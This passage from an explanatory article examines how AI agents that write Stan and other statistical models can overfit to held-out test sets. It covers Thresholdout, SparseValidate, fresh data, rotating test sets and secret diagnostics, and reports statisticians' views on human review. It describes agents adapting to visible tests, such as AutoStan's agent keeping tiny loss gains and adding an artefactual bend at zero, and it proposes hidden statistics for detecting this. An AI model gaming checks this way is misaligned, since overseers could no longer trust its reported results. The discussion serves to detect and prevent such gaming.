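4. If the two averages differ by less than the noisy threshold (with more noise added for each query), it returns the training average. The agent then learns only that the two roughly agree.
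5. Otherwise it returns the held-out average plus noise, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Because of the noise, no single held-out observation has much effect on any answer, a property known as differential privacy. The agent therefore can't learn enough about the quirks of the held-out set to exploit them. Only queries that overfit use up the held-out set, so the total number of queries can grow exponentially with its size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, points out that the number of queries that overfit can grow only with the square of that size.

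Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 held-out cases and 10,000 random predictors of a coin flip. Their simulated analyst kept the 500 most promising predictors that had the same sign in both sets. With an ordinary held-out set, the measured accuracy was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout and a threshold of 0.04, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. When 20 of the predictors did carry information, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

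The formal guarantee requires far more data than most statisticians have. For 20 queries, a tolerance of 0.1, a 5% risk of error and a budget of one, the theorem asks for about 1.1 million held-out observations. Giving each query its own fresh test set would take about 6,700 in total. The method overtakes fresh sets only when there are thousands of queries. (Dwork and colleagues say that the theoretical settings aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones.)

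Log scores don't fit the method well either, because they aren't limited to values between 0 and 1. For the helpline, a tester could set a floor of −10 on each log probability and divide by 10. But a gap of 0.15 nats between training and held-out scores would then shrink to 0.015, well below the threshold of 0.04, so the program would usually pass.

A second procedure by Dwork and colleagues, SparseValidate, is probably more useful for model-building agents. It answers any yes-or-no question about the held-out data. Suppose an agent submits programs until one passes. Every earlier answer is "fail", so the held-out data can't influence which program it writes next. If each bad program has a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that any of 20 bad programs passes is therefore at most 5%. *AutoStan*'s agent, by contrast, sees the numerical loss after each revision and can keep changes that improve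 it by 0.0004.

### Fresh data, rotation and secrecy

The most reliable defence is data that didn't exist when the agent chose its model. After three runs of Auto-Psych on a language game, Prystawski and colleagues preregistered their analysis plan and recruited 1,108 new participants. They compared the best model from each run with the best starting model. Two of the three were clearly better (z = 5.64 and z = 2.66), but the third was not (z = 0.34). Without the new data, all three would have looked like discoveries. Many fields can't collect new data so easily, because a new harvest or a new group of patients takes months or years.

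Changing the test set from time to time, as *AutoStan* suggests, limits how far an agent can adapt to any one set, but it makes each comparison less precise because each set is smaller. If a tester divides 1,000 observations into five sets of 200, the chance difference between two equally good programs is typically more than twice as large as it would be with all 1,000.

A tester can also keep some test statistics secret. The tester might show the agent the results for the mean number of calls and the days without calls, but hold back the variance and the busiest day. This requires setting aside almost no data, but it offers limited protection, because language models can predict which standard statistics a tester is likely to use. Explaining a failure also reveals the secret statistic behind it.

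The main objection to hiding diagnostics from an agent is that it then can't use them to repair unintentional mistakes. Going by the repair experiments in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, withholding all diagnostics would leave another 38 of every 100 faulty programs unrepaired, and most faults in those experiments were unintentional. A sensible compromise is to show the agent the usual diagnostics on the training data while it works, and to reserve one held-out dataset and a few statistics for a final check that returns only a pass or a fail.

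A tester could also use the withheld statistics to measure gaming. The tester would choose two sets of statistics that catch the same number of faults in programs nobody has optimised, and show the agent only one set. If the agent's finished programs pass the visible set much more often than the hidden one, the agent has adapted to the tests.

### What statisticians say about human review

Aki Vehtari, a Stan developer who helped design the current R-hat, wrote in the Stan forum that the success of the *AutoStan* agent didn't surprise him, given how many Stan examples are online. He uses Claude to write and edit Stan code himself, but doesn't fully automate the work. If he did, he would want to see the metrics for the intermediate models, provide more context, and name components that the agent should test. He warned of overfitting and of models that nobody can explain, problems that were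 already obvious in the Automatic Statistician. He wrote that agents can speed up exploration, but that users still need to understand the results because agents "do make silly things, too".

Andrew Gelman concludes in *Generate but verify* (2025) that chatbots are good at generating and bad at verifying. He connects this with the principle in Bayesian data analysis that fitting a model and checking it are different tasks. He may have been too pessimistic about verification, since review by another language model helped in the repair experiments in *Calibration, Not Compilation*. Gelman doesn't object to using language models for code. A reply under Bob's post on Alchemize, apparently Gelman's, says that the plan is not to "turn on the LLM and walk away" but to build code that people can run, alter and check.

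This kind of review can be quick when the statistical model is small. Carpenter (2026), in *LLM-generated Stan case study on Galielo’s inclined plane experiment*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a complete case study that estimates the strength of gravity from simulated data. Claude finished it in under five minutes, and Carpenter, another Stan developer, would have given a student an A for it. Writing the blog post took him longer than writing the prompt and checking the results. He lists himself as the author because he takes responsibility for the work. But he is an expert, the model was simple, and the approximate strength of gravity is well known.

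Reading a program can also reveal things that no score shows. Auto-Psych's best model of the language game has 17 parameters, while the models it started from had at most 7. One of its terms depends on whether a picture is in colour or monochrome, although none of the pictures was monochrome. The term had no effect on the predictions, so no predictive check could detect it, but anyone who knew the experiment would notice it in the code. A lower limit on `tau` in the coaching study is likewise visible in the code but not in the scores.

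*AutoStan* goes further and says that a human reviewer can always verify whether an improvement reflects real insight or adaptation to the test set. That is too optimistic. Its agent added a bend at zero that looks reasonable in the code, and Dürr, who wrote the paper, could identify it as an artefact because he had generated the data himself. With real data, a reviewer would have needed new observations to tell that it was one.

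Commenters on Gelman's post disagree about how hard reviewing is. One finds that Claude's database queries are usually wrong, but so clearly written that the errors are easy to spot. Another finds checking plausible text harder than writing it, and finding a subtle bug harder than writing the code.

The volume of output also makes review harder. Auto-Psych can propose 30 models in each round of analysis, so three runs of three rounds could produce 270 for a single domain. Reading them all would take 135 hours at half an hour each. Reviewers don't need to read the rejected models closely, but they need to know how many there were and how they scored, which a machine-written log can record. They can then spend their time on the winning model, especially its priors, fixed values and other assumptions that the data can't test.

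Review works less well when the reviewer also chooses among the results. *Fraud and the false optimism of AI for science* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, describes a common expectation among researchers that scientists will become curators who prompt agents and select from their output. A curator who picks the most appealing of 20 reports adds another round of selection that no log of the agent's work will record.

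Review also depends on having enough people who can do it. Prystawski and colleagues warn that the volume of AI-generated papers could overwhelm peer review, and that automation removes the training that teaches scientists to judge such work.
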